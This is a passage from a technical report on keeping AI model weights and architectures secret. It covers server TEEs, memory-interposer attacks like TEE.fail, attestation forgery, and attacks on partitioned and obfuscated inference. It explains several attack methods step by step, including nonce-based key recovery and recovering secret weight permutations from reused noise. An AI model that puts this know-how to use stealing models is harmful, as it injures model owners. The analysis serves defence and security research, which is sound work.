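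Rakin doubts that side channels can recover the weights of large language models. He writes in his review for Computer Architecture Today that complete recovery may be too ambitious even for smaller image models.

### What is known about language models

None of the 27 attacks that Horváth, Lauret and colleagues reviewed targeted a transformer. Two years later, Mohammadi and colleagues still described transformers as largely unexplored in this field, though their bibliography includes a few exceptions from 2025. The closest to our subject is *Energon*, by Chaudhuri and colleagues, which is about identifying transformers from a graphics chip's power use and temperature. Two others, *I Know What You Said* and *Spill The Beans*, use processor caches to discover the text a language model is handling. These attacks are a serious problem for users, but they don't reveal the model's design.

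The shortage of experiments is not good evidence that transformers are safe. In some ways they should be easier to identify than image networks, because they repeat the same layer so many times. At two bytes per weight, each layer of Mistral 7B requires the chip to read 33.6 megabytes for the query matrix, 8.4 each for the key and value matrices, 33.6 for the attention output matrix and 117.4 for each of the three feed-forward matrices. This sequence occurs 32 times, once per layer. Someone who could see these amounts would learn the number of layers and most of the sizes without decrypting any weights.

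This is a calculation rather than an experiment, and a real observer would face several complications. For one token, the list of numbers that passes between layers takes up only about 8 kilobytes, so it might never leave the chip. The observer would then see no write followed by a read to mark the boundary. Inference software also often stores the query, key and value matrices as one block, which the observer would see as a single read of 50.3 megabytes. That total fits grouped-query attention with a quarter as many keys as queries, but it fits other designs too. The observer could tell these designs apart by measuring how much data the chip stores for each new token, because it must store that token's keys and values.

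## Trusted execution environments on servers

An administrator can normally read everything in a server's memory, including the design of any model running there. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is supposed to prevent this. Intel's main TEE for servers is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, from the hypervisor and anyone who controls it. SGX, an older Intel technology, protects a single program.

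Confidential inference means running a model inside a trusted execution environment. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic describe a design for it in detail. The model's owner gives the hosting company only an encrypted copy of the model, and releases the key only to a machine that can prove what it is and which software it runs.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

The model's owner encrypts the weights and the architecture. The hosting company stores the encrypted files and starts a protected virtual machine on one of its servers. The processor blocks the hypervisor from reading the virtual machine's memory. It also encrypts whatever it writes to the memory chips, using a key that stays inside the processor.

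As the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures its software by computing a hash of each component. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. If someone modified the program to save a copy of the weights, its hash would no longer match the expected one.

The hardware lists these fingerprints in an attestation document and signs it with a key that only genuine hardware should have. The document also contains a public key that the virtual machine has just created. Anyone can use this key to encrypt a message that only the virtual machine can decrypt.

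The virtual machine sends the document to a key server, which holds the key to the model. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved software. If they match, it encrypts the model's key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it back. The hosting company's network carries these messages, but the company cannot read the key in them.

Finally, the virtual machine decrypts the model and passes it to the graphics card, which does most of the arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100 can produce its own attestation, so the software can check that the card is genuine and in its protected mode. According to Edgeless Systems, a company that sells confidential-computing software, the processor and the card encrypt everything they exchange, and this encryption appears to be the main source of overhead.

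Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a way to use cards without such protection, in which only the TEE can communicate with the card. The model then crosses the connection unencrypted, the weakness Zhu and colleagues exploited in the Hermes attack.

These steps do not protect the architecture and the weights equally:

| Step | Weights | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Hidden from the administrator | Hidden from the administrator |
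| Memory encryption | Hidden | Contents hidden, but access patterns can reveal layer sizes |
| Measurement | Not affected | Exposed if the design is part of the measured software |
| Attestation | Lets the owner refuse unknown machines | Same |
| Key release | Unlocks the weights | Unlocks the design if the owner encrypted it too |
| Encrypted link to the card | Hidden | Contents hidden, but transfer sizes may be visible |

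### Where to put a secret design

The software that the hardware measures is normally not secret. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want everyone involved to be able to audit it. The model's owner needs to know that it does not leak the weights, and users need to know that it does not leak their prompts. Because anyone could reverse-engineer this software, it should be a general-purpose loader that contains nothing specific to the model.

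This is easy if the architecture is conventional. The configuration file, which may be only a few hundred bytes, goes into the encrypted package with the weights, and the loader builds the standard layers the file specifies. But a new kind of layer needs new code, and putting that code in the loader would make it public.

The owner could instead encrypt the new code and load it after the key server has released the key. But then users can no longer check what the code does with their prompts.

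One possible compromise is to describe the new layer as a list of standard operations and encrypt the list. A list of multiplications and additions cannot open a network connection, so users would have to trust only the loader that carries out the operations. This would probably run more slowly than code written specially for the layer.

The encrypted link can also leak some of the model's design, because its encryption method, AES-GCM, does not hide the length of a message. If the loader sent each matrix of Mistral 7B separately, the host could see a transfer of 33.6 megabytes for each query matrix and 8.4 megabytes for each key matrix. Sending the whole model in blocks of equal size would avoid this.

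*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security study of NVIDIA's system, found that the processor and the card encrypt the commands they exchange through a queue in memory, but not the data that describe the queue. Those data can still be useful to an attacker, though the finding does not mean that they reveal a model's layers.

### The code that the owner has to trust

A protected virtual machine contains an operating system, software libraries and the loader, and a bug in any of them could let an attacker in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting with an empty system and adding only what the loader needs.

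Auditing the source code is not enough, because someone could tamper with the tools that turn it into a finished program. One solution is a reproducible build, which always produces exactly the same program from the same source. The owner and the hosting company can each build the program and compare the results.

The owner also has to withdraw approval from old versions of the loader. If one has a flaw, an attacker can start that version, pass attestation with its approved fingerprint, and use the flaw to read the model. The key server must also refuse to give keys to any virtual machine running in debug mode, which lets outsiders inspect its memory.

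The hardware's own software is harder to check. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) has to piece together how the system works from scattered documents and experiments. Only the part of the driver that runs in the operating system's kernel was open source, and the paper offers only informed guesses about some of the other components.

The key server can be the weakest point. Many cloud companies offer a key server as a service, with rules that release a key only to an approved TEE. This is convenient, but anyone who takes over the owner's cloud administrator account can edit the rules and decrypt the model without attacking any hardware. The owner can instead run the key server on its own computers, if it can build and protect one properly. It can also run the key server inside a TEE, which the top two of RAND's five security levels effectively require, according to Pattern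 Labs and Anthropic.

### Unencrypted memory on the graphics card

The H100 does not encrypt its memory while it runs a model. Edgeless Systems explains that the card decrypts its inputs on arrival, and from then on "everything runs in plaintext inside the GPU". In the protected mode, the card blocks outside access to this memory and turns off its performance counters, which an attacker could use as a side channel.

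The H100's main physical protection is its packaging. According to NVIDIA, the processor and its 80 gigabytes of memory share a single package. An ordinary server's main memory sits in removable modules, so an attacker can put a device between a module and its slot. The H100's memory has no such slot, so an attacker would have to open the package and probe the connections inside without destroying them. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of unofficial notes on the system, lists this kind of attack as outside the threat model.

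A shared package also makes it harder to record which memory addresses the card reads, but the card still gives off heat and radio signals.

The largest models do not fit on one card. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100s. The cards therefore have to exchange intermediate results over connections that an attacker could tap.

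NVIDIA describes its newest generation, Rubin, as the first TEE that covers a whole rack of equipment. The rack, called Vera Rubin NVL72, contains 72 graphics chips and 36 ordinary processors and is in full production, according to NVIDIA. StorageReview, a trade publication, reports that the rack encrypts the data on every connection between these chips, which should stop someone from copying a model by tapping the cables inside the rack. Encrypting the connections does not encrypt memory, though, and the data must still be readable where the chips process it.

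### What the makers exclude

The makers of trusted execution environments promise to protect data from a server's own software, even if an attacker controls the hypervisor, but they promise much less against someone with physical access to the server. Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025) notes that the threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks.

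Intel says that its memory encryption gives limited confidentiality against attackers with physical access, and that it does not stop them from changing the data or replaying old data by putting an earlier encrypted value back in memory.

AMD also excludes many side channels. AMD's *SNPeek*, a response to a research tool that measures side-channel leaks from protected virtual machines, classifies the techniques as known and out of scope. This exclusion matters more for a model's architecture than for its weights, because side channels expose the architecture more easily.

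### TEE.fail

On 28 October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik published *TEE.fail*, an attack that defeats the memory encryption of current Intel and AMD servers. It uses an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot and records the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the researchers built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

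The interposer records only encrypted data. But Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who knows what a program is likely to write can build a dictionary that matches each ciphertext to its plaintext.

A dictionary only works for data with few possible values. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, so a block holds eight weights if each is stored in two bytes. Eight such weights have about 3 × 10³⁸ possible combinations of values, too many to list. Chuang and colleagues therefore targeted the keys that sign attestation documents.

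To sign a document, the hardware picks a fresh secret number, *k*, and combines it with its permanent key, *d*. The signature contains two numbers, *r* and *s*, where *s* = (*h* + *rd*)/*k* and *h* is the hash of the document. Anyone who discovers *k* can rearrange this to find the permanent key:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r*

For example, if *h* = 5, *r* = 3, *d* = 7 and *k* = 2, then *s* = (5 + 21)/2 = 13. Anyone who sees the signature and learns that *k* is 2 can calculate *d* = (26 − 5)/3 = 7. Real signatures use numbers of up to 78 digits and arithmetic that wraps around, but the same method works.

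The signing program processes *k* in small pieces. If each piece is four bits long, it has only 16 possible values, and the program looks up a precomputed result for each one. The attackers collect the 16 corresponding ciphertexts and watch which ones the program uses. After 64 matches, they have all 256 bits of *k*. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel key by observing a single signature.

The researchers attacked a machine that had all its security updates and that Intel's system rated as fully trusted. With the key, they could sign a document stating that any computer was a genuine, protected Intel machine.

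On AMD's newest servers, the researchers extracted signing keys from a program running in a protected virtual machine, but they do not report forging AMD's attestation. AMD introduced Ciphertext Hiding to stop the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it does not stop an interposer, which reads the same data directly from the wires.

The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*), which administrators already have. Nobody was known to have used TEE.fail in a real attack when the researchers published it (The Hacker News, 2025).

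### WireTap and Battering RAM

Two groups had published related attacks a few weeks earlier, both on servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory. WireTap, by the Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers, works much like TEE.fail. Its interposer is passive, so it reads memory traffic without altering it. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost at under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

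Battering RAM, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, is an active attack. Its interposer changes the address signals sent to the memory so that two addresses lead to the same location. An attacker can then reach protected data through an address that the processor does not block. The device costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven.

Intel and AMD had already added a check for such duplicate addresses after an earlier attack by the same team. But the check runs when the server starts, and the interposer can behave normally until the check is over.

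Intel recommends an optional mode that stores a cryptographic check value with the data, which can provide extra protection against attacks that interfere with memory traffic, like Battering RAM. The mode is available on its 5th-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. It should not stop TEE.fail, because a passive interposer only listens and changes nothing for the check to detect. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the researchers extended their work to 4th-generation Xeon, 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors.

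Preventing passive attacks requires encryption that gives a different result every time, even for the same data. One way is to mix in a counter that goes up with each write, but the processor then has to store all the counters. With an 8-byte counter for every 64 bytes, for example, one terabyte of memory would need 125 gigabytes of counters. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's older SGX system for personal computers had stronger encryption. Intel dropped this on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

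Intel told the researchers that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update, so the weakness will probably last as long as the servers do.

### How a forged attestation gives away a model

Suppose an attacker extracts a key from one Intel server and then sets up an ordinary, unprotected computer. The attacker writes an attestation document that lists the fingerprints of the approved loader, adds their own public key, and signs the document with the extracted key. The model owner's key server finds a valid signature and the expected fingerprints, so it encrypts the model's key with the attacker's public key and sends it. If the attacker also has the encrypted files, they can read the weights and the architecture.

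The key server has worked as designed. Nothing in the document shows that the computer's administrator can see everything on it. The attacker doesn't need to touch the server where the model normally runs.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated much of this chain. They forged the attestation for a system that hosts programs in Intel's TEEs, and they presented an attestation from an NVIDIA card in another computer as if it came from their own. A language model chat program then passed NVIDIA's checks while running without any TEE protection. They did not steal a proprietary model, but the only missing step was to ask a key server for the model's key.

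A maker can revoke a key that it knows has leaked, but a thief has no reason to disclose the leak. The thief also needs to decrypt the design only once, and revoking the key afterwards does not affect the decrypted copy.

### Whether guards make up for the exclusion

Intel said TEE.fail did not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for the same reason, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* says the same about Battering RAM.

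AMD has sometimes released fixes for physical attacks that it considers outside its threat model. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one that could let an attacker run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD released updates for it in December 2025. It could fix this flaw in software, but chip makers can't fix the memory encryption that way.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a large, well-guarded data centre. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that a stranger cannot walk in and fit an interposer. An attack also needs control of the operating system, so a technician working alone usually could not complete it. The attack is harder still if the provider assigns hardware access and operating system control to different people.

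But the attack takes only 15 minutes by the forum post's estimate, and three by Schneier's description. Either is short enough for someone who already has a reason to open the server. KU Leuven gives maintenance staff and government surveillance as examples, and says the attacker need not leave any trace. The provider as a whole also has access to the building and administrator rights. Many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the provider, but TEE.fail means they still have to trust it, at least to guard the machines.

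A trusted execution environment that is not designed to resist physical attacks gives little protection against a determined attacker at an unguarded site. The server's owner can open the machine at any time and already controls its operating system. If a licence for the model costs a million dollars a year, an attack device that costs less than $1,000 is a small expense. Chuang and colleagues chose several of their targets from blockchain networks, which often accept any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it is.

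Unguarded machines can also endanger models that run only in guarded buildings. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker can extract a key from an unguarded server and use it to request the model.

The owner can prevent this by keeping a list of the individual processors in buildings it trusts and refusing all others. Intel says operators can show which machines they control by identifying the certificates they hold. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes another approach, which assures customers that a protected virtual machine is running in a known data centre. These checks tie the attestation to a place, so the owner again depends on the guards there.

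### Software attacks in 2026

Unlike the attacks above, several newer ones don't require physical access to the server. One is Fabricked, which researchers presented in a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. According to Tom's Hardware, it exploits the way AMD processors set up the routing of memory traffic when they start. The attack, which the researchers say works every time, lets a malicious host read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine and forge its attestation reports.

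AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* appears to cover the same flaw. It describes an attacker with administrator rights changing memory routing on some Zen 5 processors. AMD says it has released or plans to release fixes. It rates the flaw as a risk to the integrity of protected machines but not to their confidentiality, which is less severe than Tom's Hardware describes.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a more lasting problem on Milan, an older generation of AMD's server processors. The researchers used only software to run their own code on the chip's security processor and extract a secret called the root seed. The chip derives its attestation key from this seed and its firmware version, so an update normally brings a new key. Someone who has the seed can calculate the new keys too, so a machine can prove that it has the latest updates and still be insecure.

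The seed is stored in fuses that cannot be rewritten, so an update can stop further thefts but cannot replace a seed that has already leaked. The safest course for a model owner is probably to refuse Milan processors, at least for a design it wants to keep secret for years.

Security guards do not help against a software attack by the hosting company's own administrator. Installing updates promptly helps against Fabricked, but only if the owner's key server also refuses to release keys to machines without those updates.

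### Models on a customer's premises

Companies in regulated industries are among the customers for this technology. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* gives the example of Deepgram, a speech-model company that works with the security company Fortanix to keep its weights and customers' audio encrypted while the model runs. The architecture gets the same protection only if it is in the encrypted package and not in the loader.

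How much this protects a company like Deepgram depends on who controls the building. In a cloud data centre, the customer has no access to the hardware. A hospital or bank that wants to keep recordings on its premises would have the server in its own machine room, and its own staff would administer it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list deployment at such sites among the intended uses of confidential inference, but they also list physical attacks among its risks.

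Even there, a TEE makes theft considerably harder. The employee who leaked Mistral's model only had to copy files. A TEE would probably have prevented that leak, because the files would have been encrypted and the employee would have needed special equipment or an unpatched flaw to read the running program's memory. A TEE is much weaker against a customer that decides as a company to take the model, because the company can hire specialists and give them as long as they need.

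A list of trusted processors does not solve this problem, since the customer's own server has to be on the list. The arrangement also does not meet RAND's top two security levels by itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic report that those levels require a TEE that protects against physical attacks, which Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models.

The owner can limit the damage by controlling when it releases the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest logging every release and, for particularly risky models, keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to load the model. A request at an unexpected time would then fail, and the owner might see from the log that something was wrong. But some customers run a model on their own premises because they want no connection to the outside. The key server then has to be on the premises as well, where the customer can attack it too.

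## Protected hardware on edge devices and partly shielded models

Arm's TrustZone, the TEE in many phones, could in principle prevent a phone's owner from accessing a decrypted model. But Arm designed it for small jobs such as managing keys, and most models are too big for it.

### TrustZone's two worlds

TrustZone divides a processor's work into two "worlds". Android and its apps run in the normal world, and a much smaller operating system runs in the secure world. Software in the normal world cannot read the secure world's memory, even with administrator rights, so jailbreaking a phone does not by itself expose that memory.

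The phone's maker decides in advance which memory and devices belong to each world. Ordinary apps need most of them, so the secure world gets little. Moon and colleagues say the secure world typically has 10 to 32 megabytes of memory and has no access to accelerators. Saini and colleagues put the memory at 16 to 64 megabytes. Even at four bits per weight, a single layer of Mistral 7B takes 109 megabytes.

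The secure world could load a layer in pieces, but ordinary processor cores would then have to do all the arithmetic. In *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), Zhang, Gong and colleagues measured the resulting slowdown on a desktop computer with Intel's SGX. The image network VGG16 processed 103 images per second on an unprotected graphics card and 1.55 when it ran entirely inside the TEE.

Moving the accelerator into the secure world would prevent other apps from using it. Its driver would also stop working, because manufacturers write drivers for mainstream operating systems. One earlier design replays recorded accelerator tasks through a minimal driver, but can run only those tasks. Another shares the accelerator between the worlds, but requires changes to the secure monitor, the highly privileged software that separates them. Moon and colleagues think this makes phone makers less likely to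 adopt the design.

### Giving the accelerator to a protected virtual machine

Moon and colleagues' own design, ASGARD, runs the model in a protected virtual machine in the normal world. A small hypervisor, which the phone's main operating system cannot control, keeps everything else out of the virtual machine's memory. While the model is running, the hypervisor gives the virtual machine sole use of the accelerator. It then resets the accelerator before other software can use it, so that no weights remain. The virtual machine runs Linux, so the manufacturer's driver works unchanged.

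ASGARD runs on a commercially available Rockchip processor. With its protection, MobileNetV1, a small image network, took 2.01 per cent longer to run than without it. ASGARD was also 4.3 times as fast as the ASGARD paper's simulation of ShadowNet, a scheme that protects only part of the computation.

A small text-generating transformer initially ran 34 per cent slower because the accelerator could not carry out some of the model's operations and had to interrupt the processor each time it reached one. The main operating system handles interrupts, so the processor had to leave the virtual machine and return each time. Grouping these operations cut the number of exits from 38 to 20 and the slowdown to about 3 per cent.

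The largest model in these tests needed about 55 megabytes of memory. A language model of several gigabytes should also work in principle, but it would take up much of a phone's memory while it ran.

ASGARD leaks some information about the architecture. Someone who controls the main operating system can see the accelerator's interrupts, and so can tell when it has reached an operation it does not support. The time between two interrupts may reveal which operations ran in between. Moon and colleagues point out that this exposes parts of the design but not the weights. The leak is worse for original designs, because an accelerator is less likely to support a newly invented operation. Grouping the operations probably hides some of this information, although it was done to save time.

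ASGARD also does not protect against people who can probe the hardware. Arm's planned successor to TrustZone, the Confidential Compute Architecture, encrypts the protected memory, which would stop an attacker from reading a model off the memory chips. No hardware with this feature was available when Moon and colleagues wrote their paper, published in February 2025.

### How a masked calculation works

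Partitioned inference runs part of a model inside the TEE and the rest on ordinary hardware. Some schemes protect a few whole layers. Schemes for language models usually keep only lightweight operations inside, such as activation functions and normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers. The large matrix multiplications run on an ordinary accelerator or graphics chip. The TEE disguises the weights before sending them there, and some schemes disguise the inputs too.

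The small layer from the beginning of the report shows how this works. Its inputs are 3 and 1. Its first output has weights 0.5 and −2, and its second has weights −1 and 1, so the correct results before adding the biases are −0.5 and −2.

To hide the weights, the TEE multiplies those of the first output by 4 and those of the second by 3, then swaps the two outputs. To hide the inputs, it adds the secret numbers 2 and 5. The graphics chip therefore receives the inputs 5 and 6 and calculates:

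- (−3 × 5) + (3 × 6) = 3
- (2 × 5) + (−8 × 6) = −38

The TEE has already computed that the disguised weights turn the secret numbers 2 and 5 into 9 and −36. It subtracts these from the results and gets −6 and −2. It then restores their original order and divides −2 by 4 and −6 by 3, which gives the correct values, −0.5 and −2. The TEE then adds the biases and applies the activation function itself.

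The graphics chip never receives the real inputs or weights, but it still multiplies a two-by-two matrix by a list of two numbers, which is the real operation at its real size. The disguised query and key matrices of Mistral 7B would also keep their real sizes, which reveal its grouped-query attention. An observer could also count the layers.

Partitioned inference hides some of the design. The activation function and the residual connections run inside the TEE, though an observer could guess both from common practice. The number of attention heads is probably harder to hide. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent systems also leave the comparisons between tokens to the ordinary chip. Each head makes its own comparisons, so the sizes of these calculations would normally show how many heads there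 are.

A scheme can disguise some of the sizes with dummy data. *MirageNet* (2026) describes mixing fake filters into a convolutional layer and storing in the TEE the information needed to undo the disguise. Someone who counted the filters would get the wrong number, but could presumably still tell that the layer was a convolution. The ordinary chip also has to process the fake filters, so hiding a large difference in size this way would waste a lot of computation.

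### Attackers with a public model

Most developers start from a public model and train it further on their own data. Partition schemes often leave many of the resulting weights unprotected, on the assumption that they are of little use without the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this assumption against an attacker who can also download public models.

The attacker first works out the architecture from the exposed part and the model's answers, then finds a public model with the same or an equivalent architecture. They copy the exposed weights into it and keep the public weights where the real ones are hidden. Finally, they train this copy on the protected model's answers, using less than 1 per cent as many examples as the original training data contained.

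Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on one example of each of five kinds of scheme, using three image networks and four datasets. They compared each stolen copy with what the same attacker could achieve if the whole model were inside the TEE:

| Scheme | What stays in the TEE | Accuracy of the copy, relative to full protection |
|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92 times |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03 times |
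| Magnitude | The largest 1 per cent of weights, and activation functions | 3.91 times |
| SOTER | A random 20 per cent of layers | 3.76 times |
| ShadowNet | Activation functions, with the other weights disguised | 4.28 times |
| No protection | Nothing | 4.28 times |

For ResNet18 on a ten-class image classification task, for example, the attacker's copy was 20 per cent accurate when the model was fully protected and 96 per cent accurate when it was unprotected. DarkneTZ reduced the copy's accuracy only to 88 per cent. ShadowNet did no better on average than leaving the model unprotected, because the attacker could recover 95 per cent of the disguised weights.

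Putting more of the model inside the TEE helps, but to match full protection against theft, the first four schemes had to keep between 82 and 95 per cent of the computation inside, on average. That leaves little point in splitting the model. The amount needed also varied unpredictably between models and datasets.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to developers training the whole model on private data before deciding what to protect. By then, the private data may have changed every weight. They propose TEESlice, which splits the model before training. A public model runs on the ordinary chip with its weights unchanged. The developer trains small additional layers, called slices, on the private data and keeps all of them in the TEE. During training, the software repeatedly removes the least important slices as long as the model stays accurate enough.

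On average, about 5 per cent of the computation stayed inside the TEE. Stolen copies were 1.23 times as accurate as they were under full protection. Zhang and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in the protected models. VGG16 ran at 42 to 73 images per second, depending on the dataset, compared with 103 when unprotected and 1.55 when fully shielded.

TEESlice does little for a developer who wants to keep an architecture secret, because most of the model has to be a public one. The developer could put a small original component in the slices, which never leave the TEE, but not a new design for the main layers, because there would be no public model to build on.

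### Why disguised weights remain recognisable

Researchers have developed better disguises since ShadowNet, but Zhou and colleagues argue that many of them share a weakness. They examined seven schemes and found that each used one or more of the same four operations. Two are in the example above, namely reordering the outputs and multiplying each output's weights by a secret number. The others are changing a small fraction of the weights and adding a low-rank matrix, which is a large grid generated from a few short lists. Combined, they turn a weight matrix *W* into

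(*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

where *S* contains the few changed weights, *L* is the low-rank matrix, *D* does the multiplying and Π the reordering. In this notation, each output's weights form one column of *W*.

These operations don't adequately hide the proportions between the weights in a column. If a column has weights 1 and 2, multiplying them by 3 gives 3 and 6, but the second is still twice the first. An attacker can compare these proportions with those in the public model that the developer started from, where the same weights might be 1.1 and 1.9. With two weights, many columns would match about equally well, but real columns have hundreds or thousands, so the attacker can usually tell which column is which. The low-rank matrix is more of an obstacle, but dynamic schemes regularly change how they disguise the weights, and an attacker can compare several versions of the same weights to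 calculate the low-rank part and remove it.

Zhou and colleagues report that their attack, Collapse, produced accurate copies of models protected by earlier schemes, including ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, all published in 2025. The models they tested had up to 1.5 billion parameters. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes another attack on ArrowCloak, which recovered 99.92 to 100 per cent of the secret order. This attack needed the disguised weights, the public model and public information about the architecture, but no answers from the protected model.

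Adding a separate random number to every weight would hide the proportions. But to remove the effect of those numbers, the TEE would have to multiply the inputs by the whole grid of them, which is as much work as the original multiplication. The disguise therefore has to be simple enough for the TEE to undo with little computation, and the attacks exploit that simplicity.

Zhou and colleagues add two operations that mix columns and rows together. Collapse did no better on average against this new disguise than an attacker who saw only the model's answers. But the researchers tested the disguise only against the existing version of Collapse, and do not claim it is secure against an attack designed for it.

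Both attacks start from a public model closely related to the protected one. A developer who trains a new architecture from random weights would not face these attacks, because no such public model exists, but the new model's dimensions would still be visible.

### Reused noise

In February 2026, Saini and colleagues described a flaw that does not depend on a public model. One of their examples is TransLinkGuard, a scheme that shuffles the weights, so the TEE has to shuffle the inputs to match before sending them to the graphics chip. An observer who saw the same numbers enter the TEE and leave in a different order would immediately learn the secret order, so the TEE adds random noise to the numbers.

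To remove the noise afterwards, the TEE needs the result of applying the weights to that noise. Calculating this for fresh noise requires multiplying by a full matrix, which took over 70 milliseconds per layer for LLaMA-3 8B, a public language model with 8 billion parameters. The model has 32 layers, so this adds up to more than two seconds per token.

A common shortcut is to prepare a few lists of noise in advance, together with their effects, and mix them in random proportions each time. With ten lists, this takes 0.23 milliseconds per layer and reduces the memory needed per layer from 224 megabytes to about 0.7. But the noise is always a combination of the same ten lists.

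A smaller case shows why this is dangerous. Suppose the TEE has only one list of noise, which is (2, 1, 3) in shuffled order. The attacker sends zeros into the TEE and gets back pure noise, such as (4, 2, 6). They now know that in any noise the TEE adds, the first number is twice the second and the third is three times the second.

Next, the attacker sends (1, 0, 0) and gets back (6, 3, 10). The first number is still twice the second, but the third is one more than three times the second. That extra 1 is the attacker's input, so the secret order must move the first input to third place. The attacker repeats this for every other position.

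The same method works on real layers but needs more queries. LLaMA-3 8B has 14,336 positions to find in each layer, and the attack used 14,346 queries. It recovered one layer's secret order in about 6.2 minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. For LLaMA-3.1 405B, which has about fifty times as many parameters, one layer took about 101 minutes.

The reconstructed 8B model scored the same as the original on a mathematics test. It ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer needed the TEE. Preparing more lists of noise, or using a random selection of them each time, slowed the attack but did not stop it.

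Saini and colleagues ran the attacks on simulations of the protection schemes, not on commercial products. TransLinkGuard is vulnerable only if it uses prepared noise, which they argue it must to run a large model at a useful speed. Their results cover only the theft of weights, because they assume the architecture is known. That assumption is reasonable, since the graphics chip receives the matrix sizes anyway.

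### What it costs to avoid the flaw

The most direct solution is to generate fresh noise every time, but in Saini and colleagues' tests this was 37 to 55 times slower than using prepared noise. With a 128-token prompt, the protected LLaMA-3 8B took 187 seconds to produce its first token using fresh noise, compared with 3.6 seconds using prepared noise.

The TEE can also prepare noise in advance and use it only once. TEESlice allows this, and either the TEE or the model's provider can do the calculations beforehand. For a large language model, the noise is difficult to store. In a system like TransLinkGuard, one token in LLaMA-3 8B needs 14,336 numbers of noise and 4,096 numbers describing its effect in each of 32 layers, or about 2.4 megabytes at four bytes per number. A TEE with 128 megabytes could hold enough for roughly 50 tokens. It could encrypt the noise and keep it in ordinary storage,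 but a thousand tokens would need 2.4 gigabytes, and the TEE or the provider would still have to do all the multiplications beforehand.

ASGARD avoids the flaw because the protected virtual machine controls the accelerator, so nothing sent to it has to be masked. It adds only a few per cent to the running time of most of the small models tested. But the model's owner has to trust the phone's hypervisor and accept that someone with the right equipment may be able to read the memory.

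### Accelerators that decrypt the model

An accelerator could also decrypt each block of the model's weights as it arrived, using a key that never left the chip. The model file would stay encrypted in ordinary memory, so the phone's operating system would handle only encrypted data.

Tesla's Autopilot computer comes close to this, but its key is exposed on the way to the neural-network processor. GuardiaNN, a 2022 design cited by Moon and colleagues, combines TrustZone with on-chip memory and cryptographic hardware, but has no accelerator.

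The decryption circuit would have to be fast. To produce one token with a model like Mistral 7B, the chip has to read nearly all the weights, about 3.9 gigabytes in the four-bit version. At ten tokens per second, it would need to decrypt about 39 gigabytes every second.

This kind of design would hide the weights from the phone's administrator and from someone tapping the connection to memory. It would hide the architecture from the administrator only if the accelerator's instructions were encrypted too. Normally, a driver in the main operating system prepares these instructions and can read every operation and size. The model's owner would instead have to prepare the instructions in advance and encrypt them with the weights. Any operation the accelerator could not perform would also have to run somewhere protected, because sending it to the ordinary processor would reveal it.

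Encryption would still not hide how much data the accelerator reads, or from which addresses, so it would not stop attacks on memory traffic like the one by Hua, Zhang and Suh. A model small enough to stay inside the chip would avoid this leak, but it would still be exposed to attacks that use radio signals, like the one on Google's Edge TPU, because the chip has to decrypt the weights before it can use them.

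## Obfuscation and computing on encrypted data

A developer who can't rely on protected hardware can change the model itself, using obfuscation or encrypted computation, which both work on ordinary processors. Obfuscation leaves the model readable but makes it harder to understand. Encrypted computation protects the model more strongly, because the machine calculates with numbers it can't decrypt.

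### Disguising the model file

Zhou, Grundy and colleagues (2023), in *ModelObfuscator*, present a tool for TensorFlow Lite, the most common format for models in phone apps. (Mingyi Zhou, the first author, is not the Zhou behind the Collapse attack in the previous section.) The tool changes both the model file and the software library that runs it:

- It gives every layer a random name, so that a convolution might become "Tozwyu".
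- It moves the weights from the model file into the library's compiled code.
- It lists false sizes for the layers' outputs.
- It adds connections between layers that the library ignores.
- It adds decoy layers that do no useful work.

The obfuscated versions of ten test models produced exactly the same outputs as the originals. They took about 1 per cent longer to run and used 20 per cent more memory. The decoys worked less well on large models. Thirty decoy layers and thirty false connections lowered the average similarity to the original structure from 1 to 0.67, but only to 0.92 for the largest model.

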